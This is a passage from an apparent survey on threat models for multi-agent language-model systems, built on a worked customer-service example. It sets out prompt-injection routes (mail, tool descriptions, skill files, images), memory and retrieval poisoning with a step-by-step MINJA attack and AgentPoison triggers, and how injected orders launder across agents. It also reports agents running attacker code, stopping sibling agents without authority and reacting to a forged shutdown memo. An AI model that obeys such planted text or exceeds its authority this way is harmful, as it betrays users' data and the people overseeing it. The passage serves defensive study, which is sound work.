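Cai and colleagues broke all three rules in a nearly default installation of OpenClaw with command-line access added. To test memory isolation, they told the main agent to read out a file whenever a given word came up, then had it create a child to tell jokes about history. When they used the word in a message to the child, the child read out the file, although nobody had given it that instruction. With full copying, one injection into the main agent's memory reaches every session-based agent below it. A task-oriented child is affected only if its opening prompt includes the injected text.

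OpenClaw's default settings also gave child agents every tool except those for managing sessions. A child whose opening prompt had nothing to do with running commands followed instructions to make a disguised program executable, run it and set it to start at every login, and the framework did not intervene. To test termination, the researchers told a child that reported Bitcoin prices to stop another child that was tracking the price, and it complied although it had no authority over its sibling.

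The fourth failure arises because a child does not receive later changes to its parent's memory. A hostile instruction may remain active in the child after the parent has deleted it. The demonstration showed a related problem with a shared file. The main agent read the file, which was marked as safe, and recorded the file as verified. Meanwhile, a child changed the mark to "compromised", but the record of the successful check remained.

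All four failures also occurred with models from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, so Cai and colleagues blame the framework rather than the models. They report no success rates, so their tests show that the failures can happen but not how often. Two other frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes, create only task-oriented child agents and pass on less memory, and the attack on a sibling does not apply to them. But Cai and colleagues attribute this mostly to missing features, so a later version could introduce the problem.

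Cai and colleagues propose a registry that would fix each child's tools and capabilities at creation, grant none that its parent lacks, and refuse any other call. Only a parent could then authorise stopping its child. A memory filter would divide the parent's memory into segments labelled public, task-local or privileged, and copy to the child only the segments its role permits. A log of changes would let a child check whether its parent had withdrawn something before acting on it. Cai and colleagues explain how these repairs would have blocked the attacks they demonstrated. However, they did not test the repairs, and they leave the accurate labelling of memory to future work.

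Another weakness of the proposed filter is that its labels rank segments by sensitivity but do not record who wrote them, so hostile text from a public web page could be labelled public and passed to every child. The registry would not stop C from running an attacker's script either, because running code is part of C's role. The example assistant could therefore fail its objective on integrity of control even if both repairs worked as designed.

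### Objectives that conflict

Meeting one objective can make another harder to meet. Under the termination rule, an agent that watches its siblings for signs of compromise could not stop one itself. It would have to ask their parent to do it, and the parent might be compromised too. Traceability requires a log of what each agent has read, but that log contains customers' records and must itself be protected.

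Protecting confidentiality and integrity can also reduce availability. If suspicious mail always stops the task, an attacker who only wants to stop the work can do so by sending some. Asking the employee to approve each risky step avoids this, but *APPA* notes that mandatory approvals make agents less useful and wear people out. Jamshidi's experiments illustrate a trade-off between risk and performance. Removing the risk terms from his method for selecting agents raised its quality score by 2.3 percent and its risk score by 40 percent. Because the risk score comes from assigned values, the comparison is weak evidence about real attacks.

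A threat model should therefore state which objective takes priority when two conflict. For the example assistant, a late reply does less harm than a leaked contract, so confidentiality should take priority over availability.

### Listing actions instead of outputs

People often object that nobody can list all unsafe outputs in advance. Jamshidi's set U consists of a few named categories, but an attacker may find a harmful sentence that fits none of them. Whether a sentence is harmful can also depend on who reads it. For example, a letter to Halden can safely mention a discount that would be a breach if it appeared in a letter to Morrow.

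Actions are easier to list, because an agent can affect the outside world only through the tools and messages already shown in the graph. An email can ask for Halden's contract in any number of ways, but each has to end in one of a few actions that send data out. Costa and colleagues check the labels on a tool call just before it runs, so they don't have to judge the wording that led to it.

The reply is less convincing for C, because the single entry "run code" on the list covers almost any effect. The company would have to break it down into effects that the operating system can control, such as opening a connection or writing outside a working folder. Harm can also occur without a forbidden action, as when a false price list changes the amount of Halden's refund. The company can restrict which sources the amount may come from, but it can only estimate how often the amount will be wrong.

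## Stating who the attacker is and where it gets in

Whether the example assistant keeps Halden's records safe depends on who is trying to get them. A stranger can only send mail and hope that R opens it. The firm that supplies R's mail tool can change the text of all the mail R receives. A design that withstands the stranger may fail against the supplier, so a threat model has to specify which attacker each objective must hold against.

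### Six attributes of an attacker

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes an attacker by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. An external attacker has no access to the system and can only plant content where an agent may read it. A semi-trusted attacker, such as an employee, has limited legitimate access. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a model, tool or framework that the system depends on. The attacker's knowledge ranges from black-box (only inputs and outputs) through gray-box (the architecture as well) to white-box (everything, including the model's weights). The goal is to breach confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the attack is either a single interaction or a sustained campaign.

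Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, point out that attackers in the same position may differ in whether they can alter messages, shared state or tools. For example, two strangers may both email the company, but one can do more if R also opens that sender's attachments.

Threat models also rarely give the attacker a single level of knowledge. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) starts with an attacker who knows the honest agents' answers, the rule for combining them and the model used by the manager agent that combines them. It then removes each piece of knowledge and gives the attacker a substitute, such as answers from other agents or a pool of models in place of the manager's. Keeping such details secret may therefore only make the attack take more work. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the interaction graph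 and every agent's role, so that security does not depend on hiding them.

A threat model needs to state the attacker's goal in more detail than the word "integrity". *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026), a defence that checks tool calls, covers only actions that the user's request did not authorise. It excludes injections that merely make an agent summarise an email incorrectly. It would also exclude a false carrier price that only changed the refund, as Triedman and colleagues do.

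Chu's four attributes leave out the attacker's budget and whether the attacker learns from failure. *SkillJect* (2026) includes both in an attack on skill files, which are instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. One agent writes a hostile skill file, a second carries out tasks with it, and a third inspects the record and reports what happened. The first agent then revises the file, and the cycle repeats until the attack works or a preset budget runs out. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests its defence against seven handwritten attacks and leaves out optimised ones.

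In a threat model for the example assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who can publish web pages and send the company up to 200 emails over a month. The stranger wants Halden's contract, and knows the graph and the agents' roles but not the model's weights or any customer's records. After each failure, the stranger sees only the company's reply and rewrites the email.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

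Published studies give their attackers very different powers. In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), the attacker can add tools to the agent and write part of its standing instructions. In *What Guides the Agent?*, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the user and the agent's setup are trusted, but the attacker fully controls outside resources.

| Study | Where the attacker acts | Knowledge and limits | Goal |
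|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Tools, standing instructions, the user's prompt, memory | Knows its own tools but not the agent's model | Make the agent use the attacker's tools |
| Gao and colleagues | Tool descriptions and results from outside providers | Cannot change the user's request or the agent | Cause an unintended tool call |
| Sequeira and colleagues | Content from third parties, such as mail and attachments | Cannot alter content in transit or change tool code | Cause an unauthorised action |
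| Li and colleagues | Some of the channels between agents | Knows the graph, roles and kinds of task; cannot read memory | Cause a wrong answer or an unauthorised action |
| *SkillJect* | A skill file and the files that come with it | Learns from the record of each attempt | Run a hidden payload |
| Ying and colleagues | The user's request or retrieved content | Cannot change the agent, its instructions or its tools | Cause an unauthorised tool call |

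Zhang and colleagues report average attack success rates as high as 84.30 percent. That figure is weak evidence of how often a stranger who can only send email would succeed, because even their definition of indirect injection assumes that the attacker has added a tool to the agent's list as well as planted text in a tool result.

Attack results within a single paper can also be hard to compare. Ying and colleagues tested an attack that simply appends a hostile task to otherwise normal text. With no defence in place, it succeeded 97.00 percent of the time in the user's request and 2.78 percent of the time in retrieved content. The first figure comes from a set of language-processing tasks and the second from AgentDojo, where agents use tools over several steps, so the gap may reflect the tasks as much as the attacker's position.

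### Five positions

Many studies assume that users are honest, which makes the user the easiest attacker to overlook. The assumption suits a personal assistant, whose user owns the data. In the example assistant, however, an employee may be entitled to see Halden's records but not those of another department's customers. The threat model can therefore list the employee as trusted for one objective and as a possible attacker for another.

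An outsider who writes content for the system to read has no account and may never learn whether the attack worked. The attack also depends on someone else making a request, because a hostile email has no effect until R opens it.

An attacker who supplies a tool or skill gets in with the company's consent. They can supply both text for the model to read and code for the computer to run, and may change either in an update after the company has reviewed the first version.

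A malicious remote agent belongs to another organisation and takes part in the work. The example assistant has no remote agents, but it would if C delegated currency conversion to an outside agent. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) examines the protocols that such agents use, including A2A, in which each agent publishes a card listing its abilities. Signing the card is optional, so an attacker can forge a card or exaggerate the abilities on it. A2A also cannot stop an agent from passing on permissions beyond those it received. Zheng and Zhang propose a rule that an agent may delegate only a subset of its original permissions.

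An attacker who can alter messages in transit does not need to control an agent. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) treats this as separate from planting an attacker inside the system and from attacking an agent directly. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) assumes such attackers can intercept traffic, reuse access tokens and falsify metadata, but cannot fully compromise the model. If all five agents of the example assistant run on one machine, the attacker would first have to break into the harness. Yang and colleagues classify control of shared components, such as the coordinator or message router, as a separate position.

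### The network attacker and the traitor

Two older attacker models still influence this work. The first is from Dolev and Yao's *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983). Their attacker can obtain any message on the network, start conversations as a legitimate user and receive messages from others, but cannot break the encryption.

One of their examples shows how much damage the attacker can still do. Alice encrypts a secret so that only Bob can read it, and sends it with both their names unencrypted. Under the protocol, Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the same secret for the named sender and returning it. The attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and forwards it. Bob follows the protocol and encrypts the secret for the attacker, who can now read it. Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part prevents the attack.

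A stranger who emails the example assistant has far fewer powers, since he cannot read or replace what O sends to D. But a sentence in his email can change what R does next, whereas Dolev and Yao's attacker cannot change what Bob does. Bob's steps are fixed, so he simply returns any secret Alice sends. A signature on R's report would prove that R sent it, but not that the ideas in it came from R or the employee. Zheng and Zhang therefore add prompt injection to the Dolev–Yao attacker's powers, together with false claims of ability and excessive delegation.

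In the second model, some participants may be traitors. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe generals around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may send conflicting messages to the others. With oral messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, so a group of five can tolerate one traitor.

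*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts this model to language-model agents. A Byzantine agent is one that sends unreliable information in some round, through error or because it is adversarial, and the other agents cannot tell which. This definition includes agents that do harm when nobody is attacking, which the network attacker model does not. *SentinelAgent* (2025) likewise lists poorly defined roles and model errors as threats alongside hostile prompts.

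A benign agent that starts serving the attacker after reading one email counts as Byzantine under this definition. It is hard to set an upper limit on the number of such agents in advance. The attacker controls none of the example assistant's agents at the start, but the email may compromise R, whose report may compromise O, whose messages may compromise the rest. Yang and colleagues warn that shared models, prompts and sources can make agents behave alike, so their failures may not be independent. They add that the total number of agents is not fixed either when agents can create others during a run.

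The paper on Byzantine faults instead sets a local limit on how many Byzantine neighbours an agent may have. This doesn't help the example assistant either, because D's only neighbour is O, and even a limit of one allows every message D receives to be unreliable.

Some experiments look more encouraging. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language-model agents often did better than the classical limit. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they maintained consensus with up to six malicious agents out of seven. Lamport and colleagues' guarantee has to hold whatever the traitors do, while an experiment covers only the behaviour it tests, so the two results are compatible. Mathematics is also a favourable case because an honest agent can work out the answer for itself, whereas W cannot work out whether a complaint really came from Halden.

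### How text gets in

Zhang and colleagues say an agent's action depends on five inputs: its standing instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier tool calls, the list of tools and any memories it retrieves. An attacker needs to get text into only one of them. Text planted in memory or other storage can take effect long afterwards, while text in the other inputs works if the agent reads it just once.

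**User input** reaches O first. The harness puts whatever the employee types or pastes into O's context and marks it as the user's request. O treats this text as its task and divides the work among the other agents. Hostile text here doesn't need to be disguised as a request, because the harness has already labelled it as one.

**Web pages and mail** reach R first. The attacker publishes a page or sends an email, and an ordinary request later leads R to open it. The harness adds the tool's output to R's context, including any text that a browser or mail program would not display. R reads all of it before choosing its next step. If C's code downloads a web page and prints it, the text reaches C first.

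**Tool results** include much more than pages and mail. C may read an error message from a package or a reply from an outside currency service. D may be the first agent to read an outsider's words even when it searches internal records, because a customer may have typed the delivery note in an order. Chu blames most attacks of this kind on a reversal of trust, in which most implementations treat tool output as highly trustworthy when agents should give it less authority than the developer, the operator or the user. The specification of MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools, requires servers to sanitise their output, but Zheng and Zhang found that the official software kit did not. Even a compliant server would have difficulty removing hostile sentences, since they can look like ordinary ones.

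**Tool descriptions** can carry an attack to an agent that never calls the tool. When the company installs a tool, the harness adds its name, description and parameters to the context of each agent that can use it. If the company gives W a translation tool, W is the first agent to read the supplier's text, even though it never opens a web page. If the harness offers every tool to every agent, the description reaches all five agents at once.

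**Skill files** carry more text, and the agent is meant to follow them. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a skill as a folder containing a SKILL.md file and sometimes scripts or further documents. When the model starts, the harness loads the skill's name and description into the standing instructions. The agent reads the rest of the file only when it considers the skill relevant, and the file may direct it to a script. In the example assistant, a skill for analysing spreadsheets would probably reach C first, and C can run the script.

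The short description at the top is therefore the part that the agent is certain to read. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a reviewer who studies the body but skims the description has checked the less important part. The paper also distinguishes a malicious skill from a benign one that fetches malicious content. The skill's author is the attacker only in the first case. In the second, reviewing the file will not reveal the content that the skill fetches later.

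*Skill-Inject* (2026), a benchmark built from 23 skills, varies how much of a skill the attacker controls. The weakest attacker inserts one line into the body, a stronger one also adds a script, and the strongest changes the description too. In 126 of the benchmark's 202 attack-task pairs, the attack uses instructions that may be legitimate or harmful depending on the circumstances. For example, a line telling C to copy every report to a backup server is harmless if the company owns the server.

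Hostile skills are hard to filter because every skill consists of instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions hidden in data can't distinguish hostile skills from harmless ones. *SkillSecurer* (2026) describes a benchmark of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 matched harmless skills. Rule-based scanners found only 21 to 35 percent of the prompt-injection and agent-control attacks in it, while detectors based on language models found up to 98 percent. These detectors also have to read the hostile text, so an adaptive attacker could try to write a skill that deceives both the detector and the agent.

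**Images** can carry instructions if the agents' model accepts them. Halden might attach a photograph of a damaged parcel, and R would open it to describe the damage. The model processes the image together with the text, so it may follow words printed on a label in the picture. A filter that checks only the body of the email would miss those words. An attacker who knows the model's weights could also try to alter the pixels in ways that people do not notice, but this requires much more knowledge than photographing a label.

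### Agents that serve an attacker who does not control them

Even if an attacker controls none of the example assistant's five agents, the agents cannot safely trust each other's messages, though people often conclude that they can. The stranger who emails R can get a request to D through R and O without logging in to anything or changing any agent's instructions, much as Lee and Tiwari's planted prompt reached agents that never saw the document containing it.

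Gao and colleagues call an agent "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it has no hostile intent but may mistake an attacker's text for an instruction. Sequeira and colleagues similarly trust the underlying model at the start of a run but assume that what it reads during the run may compromise it. The same caution applies to monitors and to any agent that reads another agent's output. *SentinelAgent* trusts its monitor and gives it privileged access to the record of the run, but if a monitor is a language model, the attacker's text in that record may influence it too.

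A threat model is more accurate if it assigns trust to an agent at a particular step, according to what the agent has read. R is trustworthy before it opens the email. After that, the threat model should assume that R may be serving whoever wrote the email, until the harness clears R's context. The same applies to O after R reports back, and to D after O's next message. The design should not depend on R resisting the email, even though not every email will take over the system.

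## Poisoned memory, retrieval stores and shared notes

A note that R saves about a hostile email remains in the store even after the harness clears R's context. Context poisoning means planting false text or instructions in such a store, which can be an agent's memory, a collection of documents or the shared notes M. In an example from *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), one agent saves poisoned input in shared session memory in the first week, and a later agent activates it by innocently referring to the earlier work.

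### How stored text gets into a context

A store usually holds far more text than a model can read at once, so the harness has to pick a few entries for each step. When an agent saves a note, a separate embedding model converts the note into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When an agent later asks a question, the harness converts the question in the same way and searches for the notes that point most nearly the same way. A common measure is cosine similarity:

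sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q is the question's vector, m is the note's, q · m is the sum of the products of the numbers in the same position in each, and |q| and |m| are the vectors' lengths. For example, with two numbers per vector, a question at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 to a note at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.6 to a note at (0, 1).

The harness then inserts the k highest-ranked notes into the context. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) when the store is a collection of documents and the model answers from the search results.

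Some memory systems also score notes by recency and importance. The recency score falls as a note ages, and the importance score is often a rating that a model gives the note when an agent saves it. Suppose C searches M for the carrier's pallet rate, the harness adds the three scores, and recency halves every week. With invented values, the notes might rank as follows.

| Note in M | Age in days | Relevance | Recency | Importance | Total |
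|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pallet rate is 30 euros (from an email that called the change urgent) | 7 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| Morrow prefers replies by email | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.70 |
| The pallet rate is 41 euros (from the carrier's site) | 14 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.65 |

If the harness inserts two notes, C sees the false rate and a useless remark about Morrow. It doesn't see the true rate, which would have ranked first on relevance alone. An attacker can exploit ranking by recency by choosing when to write, or ranking by importance by making a note sound important. Some self-copying prompts manipulate the importance rating.

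Cai (2026), in *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, found that an agent's repeated retrieval can concentrate on a small core of memories, and that this pattern was strongest when a language model chose actions based on meaning. Cai did not study attacks, but the finding suggests that the damage from a poisoned note depends heavily on whether it joins that core.

### Being retrieved and having an effect

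A poisoned entry must meet two conditions once it is in the store. The search has to return it for the request the attacker cares about, and the model has to act on it after reading it. The chance that an attack works is therefore

P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(effect, if retrieved).

The two conditions require different wording. A text that repeats the expected question will rank high in the search but have no effect by itself, while a persuasive lie may not resemble the question enough to be retrieved. An attacker can combine the two by writing one sentence that matches the question and another that makes the false claim.

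*PoisonedRAG* (2024) demonstrated such an attack on systems that answer questions from a large collection. The attacker chose a question and a wrong answer, then added five texts written to produce that answer. The attack succeeded 90 percent of the time in a collection of millions of texts. The collection's size offered little protection because the search selects texts by similarity to the question, so unrelated documents do not displace the attacker's. If the harness inserts only five texts, the attacker's can be all of them. The paper gives one method for attackers who know the system's internals and another for those who do not. None of the defences it tested was sufficient.

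Those results are from models that are now old, but *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and still reports better results than existing attacks. A single text is harder to notice, but it is also harder to make effective, since honest texts may appear beside it in the context and contradict it.

An attacker may want a planted entry to have no effect until a chosen moment. *AgentPoison* (2024) does this with a trigger, a short phrase that the attacker wants to appear in a later request. The attacker plants malicious demonstrations (worked examples for the agent to copy) in the agent's memory or document collection. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a program then searches for a phrase that moves the vector of any request containing it into a region away from ordinary requests. The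 nearest entries in that region are the attacker's. Requests without the phrase should retrieve ordinary entries, so a tester who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to find the problem.

*AgentPoison* worked on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent without retraining their models. But the attacker has to write to the store and also get the phrase into a later request. In the example assistant, a stranger might get the phrase into a request by putting it in a complaint that O quotes when it searches M.

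*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) removes the need for access to the store. Its attack, MINJA, works through ordinary questions to an agent that saves its finished tasks and reuses them for other users. Suppose the example assistant does this, and a dishonest employee wants colleagues who ask about Halden to get Morrow's contract terms. The attack would go through these steps:

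1. The employee asks about Halden's terms and adds a hint that Halden's records are now under Morrow's name. MINJA calls the hint an indication prompt.
2. The agent writes the link between the two customers into its own reasoning, as a "bridging step", and saves the reasoning with the question.
3. The employee asks similar questions with shorter and shorter hints. The agent retrieves its earlier records and keeps making the same link, until it does so with no hint at all.
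4. A colleague asks an ordinary question about Halden. The search returns the saved records, and the agent looks up Morrow's contract.

The agent wrote every record, and the last ones pair a normal question with normal-looking reasoning. The attack depends on users sharing a memory, so the paper recommends isolating each user's memory and using strong user authentication.

### Results on newer memory systems

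An attacker can also poison an agent's memory without being a user. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested an attack called GhostWriter, which reaches the memory through an email or a calendar invitation. The researchers wrote 16 scenarios and ran them on several memory designs and models, with no active defence. They first checked whether the agent had saved the hostile text, then gave it a harmless request to see whether the text took effect. On average, the agents saved the text in 98 percent of cases and it took effect in about 60 percent. The lowest average for the text taking effect was 28 percent, for a memory design called ExpeL with a Llama model.

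Storage was therefore almost certain, and most of the failed attacks failed after that step. Some attacks failed without being resisted, because one combination of memory design and model had trouble with the harmless request itself, often asking for more information or calling the wrong tool. A more capable model in the same design might complete both the request and the attack. The researchers ran each harmless request only once, so the rates for single combinations are rough.

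In the earlier *Breaking Agents* (2024), injected commands never worked when the researchers placed them in memory, though they worked in 75 to 90 percent of attempts when they came in the user's instruction. The commands were meant to make agents repeat an action endlessly or call the wrong function. After a successful endless-loop attack, agents also behaved normally when given the same request without the hostile text. MINJA may have succeeded where these attacks failed because its records look like the agent's own work, whereas a bare command looks out of place among memories. The earlier tests also used older models and had a different goal, so they don't show that memory in current systems is safe.

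The attacker may also be one of the agents. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), three agents, one of them malicious, discuss each task for two rounds. Over ten tasks, the malicious agent gets three chances to attach a harmful "correction" to the group's work. If the group solves the task, the correction goes into memory together with a good solution. When the record is retrieved for a later task, the malicious agent points out that it applies and encourages the others to use it.

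The study includes runs in which the malicious agent takes part in the final discussion but no poisoned record exists. Tests of shared memory often need this comparison. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether the poisoned memory or the malicious agent's arguments changed the answer.

### False facts and planted instructions

A planted instruction tells an agent to do something, such as sending a file to an address, whereas a false fact leaves the agent's task alone and changes what the agent believes while doing it. In an example from *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), a planted entry is meant to make the agent answer that Groundhog Day falls on March 15 instead of February 2. The entry has the same format as genuine records, and its text describes an alternate universe in which important dates have shifted.

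A filter for prompt injection detects text meant to direct the agent, such as commands or claims of authority. The Groundhog Day entry contains no such text, and neither does a note that gives the pallet rate as 30 euros, so a stricter filter would still miss them. Apart from the number, the note could be identical to the genuine one. To catch it, a checker would have to compare the rate with the carrier's site or have a record that it came from an unverified email.

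Some poisoned entries are examples rather than commands or simple facts. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) describes MemoryGraft, an attack that plants records of tasks that supposedly went well. Agents that learn from experience tend to imitate such records when a similar task comes up. For example, a record might describe an earlier refund that C calculated quickly, without comparing the invoice with D's records. C could then skip the comparison on a new refund.

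Honest text can also become harmful when it is stored. *MemSecBench* (2026) shows how a temporary instruction can become permanent when its time limit is lost from memory. For example, an employee might tell O to send drafts to a colleague's stand-in for one week. If the saved note leaves out "for one week", the stand-in may keep receiving customers' data after losing the right to see it. A filter that looks for hostile text would not catch this error, because there was no attacker and the instruction was legitimate.

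*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes evidence that ordinary defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning, and that agents that write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit. Showing an agent a correct note next to the false one may help, but the result is hard to predict. In an experiment in *The Envelope Layer*, a model that faced conflicting past experiences stopped reusing either of them instead of settling on a compromise.

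### One false note in M

Suppose someone at Morrow wants a bigger refund from the company. The carrier's true rate is 41 euros per pallet, and Morrow paid 45 euros for each of 12 pallets, so the company owes it 48 euros. The attacker poses as the carrier and emails the company to announce a rate of 30 euros. R reads the email while doing other work and saves the rate in M. A week later Morrow complains, and an employee asks O for a refund figure and a letter. The agents look for rates in M before they check the web.

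| When | Which agent reads the text | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | R reads the email and writes the note | The employee's request that day gets a correct answer, and no refund is wrong yet |
| A week later | D retrieves the note while looking for Morrow's shipments | Nothing, because D does not use rates |
| A minute later | C retrieves the note and runs its refund script | The refund comes to 180 euros instead of 48 |
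| After that | W retrieves the note to explain the figure | The letter gives 30 euros as the carrier's rate |

The attack compromises the integrity of the answer but not confidentiality. It also leaves the integrity of control intact, as long as the script reads the rate as a number. A monitor that watches only for unusual actions would therefore miss it.

Traceability also fails if the notes in M don't record their authors. The agreement between W's letter and C's figure might reassure the employee, even though both rely on the same note.

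The false rate can also remain after R's note is deleted. If W saves a summary of the letter in M, that summary contains the rate without mentioning the email, and the next search for a pallet rate could return it.

An instruction could spread the same way but breach different objectives. If R had saved a line telling agents to check all shipment tables with an outside service, C might have sent Morrow's records there a week later, breaching confidentiality and integrity of control.

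If each agent had a private store, the note would stay with R unless R repeated it in a message. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that one summariser serving many agents can link them much as a shared store does. Child agents that inherit R's memory would also receive the note. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies attacks that pass between different people's assistants through shared files.

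### Eight simulated towns

Most of these experiments cover one planted text and a short series of tasks. In 2026 Emergence AI, a New York startup, ran a much longer experiment, Emergence World 2, with eight simulated towns of ten agents each. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), the towns started out identical except for their models. Seven used a single model each, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth mixed several. The agents could keep long-term notes and had over 120 tools, including ones for talking, voting, running code and transferring money. Inc. Russia reports that most towns ran for 16 days. The mixed town ran for 21, and the Grok town ended on the fourth day, when its agents had run out of energy, so only seven towns faced the attacks.

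The first attack began on the fourth day and came through the agents' mailboxes and the town noticeboard. One message from an unknown sender linked to a hostile page that offered free credit and code to run. A second appeared to come from a resident. A third contained the code itself, so it would also reach agents that had not opened the link.

Agents in all seven towns recognised the attack and warned others, but some then opened the link, ran the code or saved it. In the town that ran on a Mistral model, three agents filed the attacker's code and an address for sending out data in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation. None of the towns removed what the attack left behind.

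In the Gemini town, an agent found the attacker's link in an old message about 46 hours after the campaign had ended and tried to open it again, saying it wanted to discover the system's secrets. The researchers had already taken the page down, so the visit did no harm. Techno-Science describes the address as one the agents remembered, but according to Qubit's more detailed account, it was still in the old message. The mailbox therefore counts as a store in a threat model, just as the notes do, because both kept the address available after the attack seemed to be over.

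The second attack, on the tenth day, was a memo forged in the town hall's name, which falsely claimed that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI systems, including the town. No town checked the claim before reacting. Agents in the DeepSeek town published a refutation after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but over the next five days agents still treated the shutdown as real in more than 500 model queries. In 56 of these, the agent was the one that had published the refutation. Adding a correction to a store evidently doesn't guarantee that later steps will use it.

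The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but it is weak evidence about how often they happen or which model is safest. Each model ran only one town by itself, and the researchers built the towns to expose weaknesses. Emergence also sells services based on its recommended approach of restricting what agents can do instead of relying on their judgement. Qubit notes that the data are public, so others can check the findings.

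### Tests that end too soon

A common way to test an agent is to give it a hostile email, let it finish the request and check for damage. In the Morrow example, that test would end on Monday with a correct answer and no forbidden action, which would count as a success for the defence even though the false rate was already in M. Similarly, in the Gemini town, a check just after the campaign would have missed the attempt to open the link 46 hours later.

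Testers often reset the store between cases so that one case doesn't affect the next. This is sensible for attacks that take effect immediately, but it deletes the text planted by a delayed attack before that text can do anything. The measured success rate for delayed attacks will therefore be zero however vulnerable the system is.

A small effect per task can add up over many tasks. If a stored note has a 5 percent chance of changing the result of each later task, independently of the others, the chance that it changes at least one of 50 tasks is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Real tasks are not independent, because a note about pallet rates will come up often in refund cases and rarely elsewhere. A test therefore needs to include later requests that resemble the ones the attacker is targeting, and adding more unrelated requests won't make up for leaving those out.

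Checking the store for hostile text after the first session would detect poisoning earlier, but it measures only the first stage of the attack. In the GhostWriter tests, this check would have given a figure of 98 percent, although the attack took effect in about 60 percent of cases. *MemSecBench* tests whether the harmful meaning is still in memory after writing, whether an agent later recalls it and causes a real consequence, and whether someone can remove or correct it without damaging the memories the agent needs. The last test matters for M because deleting every note about carrier rates would remove the true one along with the false one.

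Testers can avoid waiting weeks by testing the attack in two parts. In the first test, they send hostile mail and count how often R saves a harmful note. In the second, they put such notes in M themselves, backdate them, and run ordinary refund requests with fresh contexts to see how often the attack succeeds. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate for the whole attack, provided the second test uses notes that R wrote in the first. A tester's own note may be clearer or more suspicious than any R would have saved.

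## Compromised messages between agents

Text planted in a store takes effect only if a later search returns it. A message is more likely to reach its target, because the harness puts it directly into the receiver's context and the receiver has to decide what to do next.

### One hop, step by step

Suppose a stranger emails the company a complaint with a file attached, and one line of the email says that the file opens only if someone runs it as a program. R has no tool for running programs. The line can still reach C, which does:

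1. R's mail tool returns the email, and the harness adds it to R's context with a tag marking it as tool output.
2. R writes a report to O. The line in the email influences the report, as everything in R's context does, and R writes that someone has to run the attachment before anyone can read it.
3. The harness delivers the report to O under R's name. The tag that marked the line as tool output stays behind in R's context.
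4. O cannot finish the employee's request without the attachment, so it decides to call C.
5. O tells C to run the file. C's standing instructions tell it to do what O asks, and running files is its job.

The stranger's claim looked more authoritative at each step. It began as text in an email, R reported it as a finding, and the orchestrator then issued it as an order. Each message came from the agent named as its sender and looked like ordinary office work. C could do the most harm, but it was the agent least able to detect the deception because it never saw the email. R's report may have left out any odd wording that might have warned C.

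The hop can also fail. R may ignore the line, or O may ask the employee before running anything. When the hop succeeds, the attacker's influence can pass from R to O in three ways, each leaving different evidence.

| Mechanism | What O receives | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Relaying | The stranger's instruction or false claim, repeated by R | The email contains it, but the employee's request does not |
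| Laundering | A report from R that the work has hit a problem | The problem never existed |
| Altering in transit | A message that R did not write | R's log and O's context contain different texts |

The example above is laundering because R reported a problem and O worked out the harmful step itself. If R had written "the customer asks us to run the attachment", the example would have been relaying.

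### Relaying a wrong answer

An agent can relay a false claim without anyone instructing it to. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often one agent adopts another's mistake. A first agent drafted an answer to a question or a database query, and a second agent gave the final answer using its own evidence, such as retrieved passages. The researchers kept that evidence the same and either showed the second agent the draft or hid it.

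The researchers tested five models as the second agent on five sets of tasks. Seeing the draft made the second agent answer wrongly in 297 (11 percent) of the 2,667 cases it could answer correctly alone. The rate reached 32 percent for one combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 cases they checked by hand, the second agent had copied the draft's particular mistake. In the example assistant, C might repeat R's claim that Halden overpaid by 300 euros, even though D's shipments show that the figure is 212.

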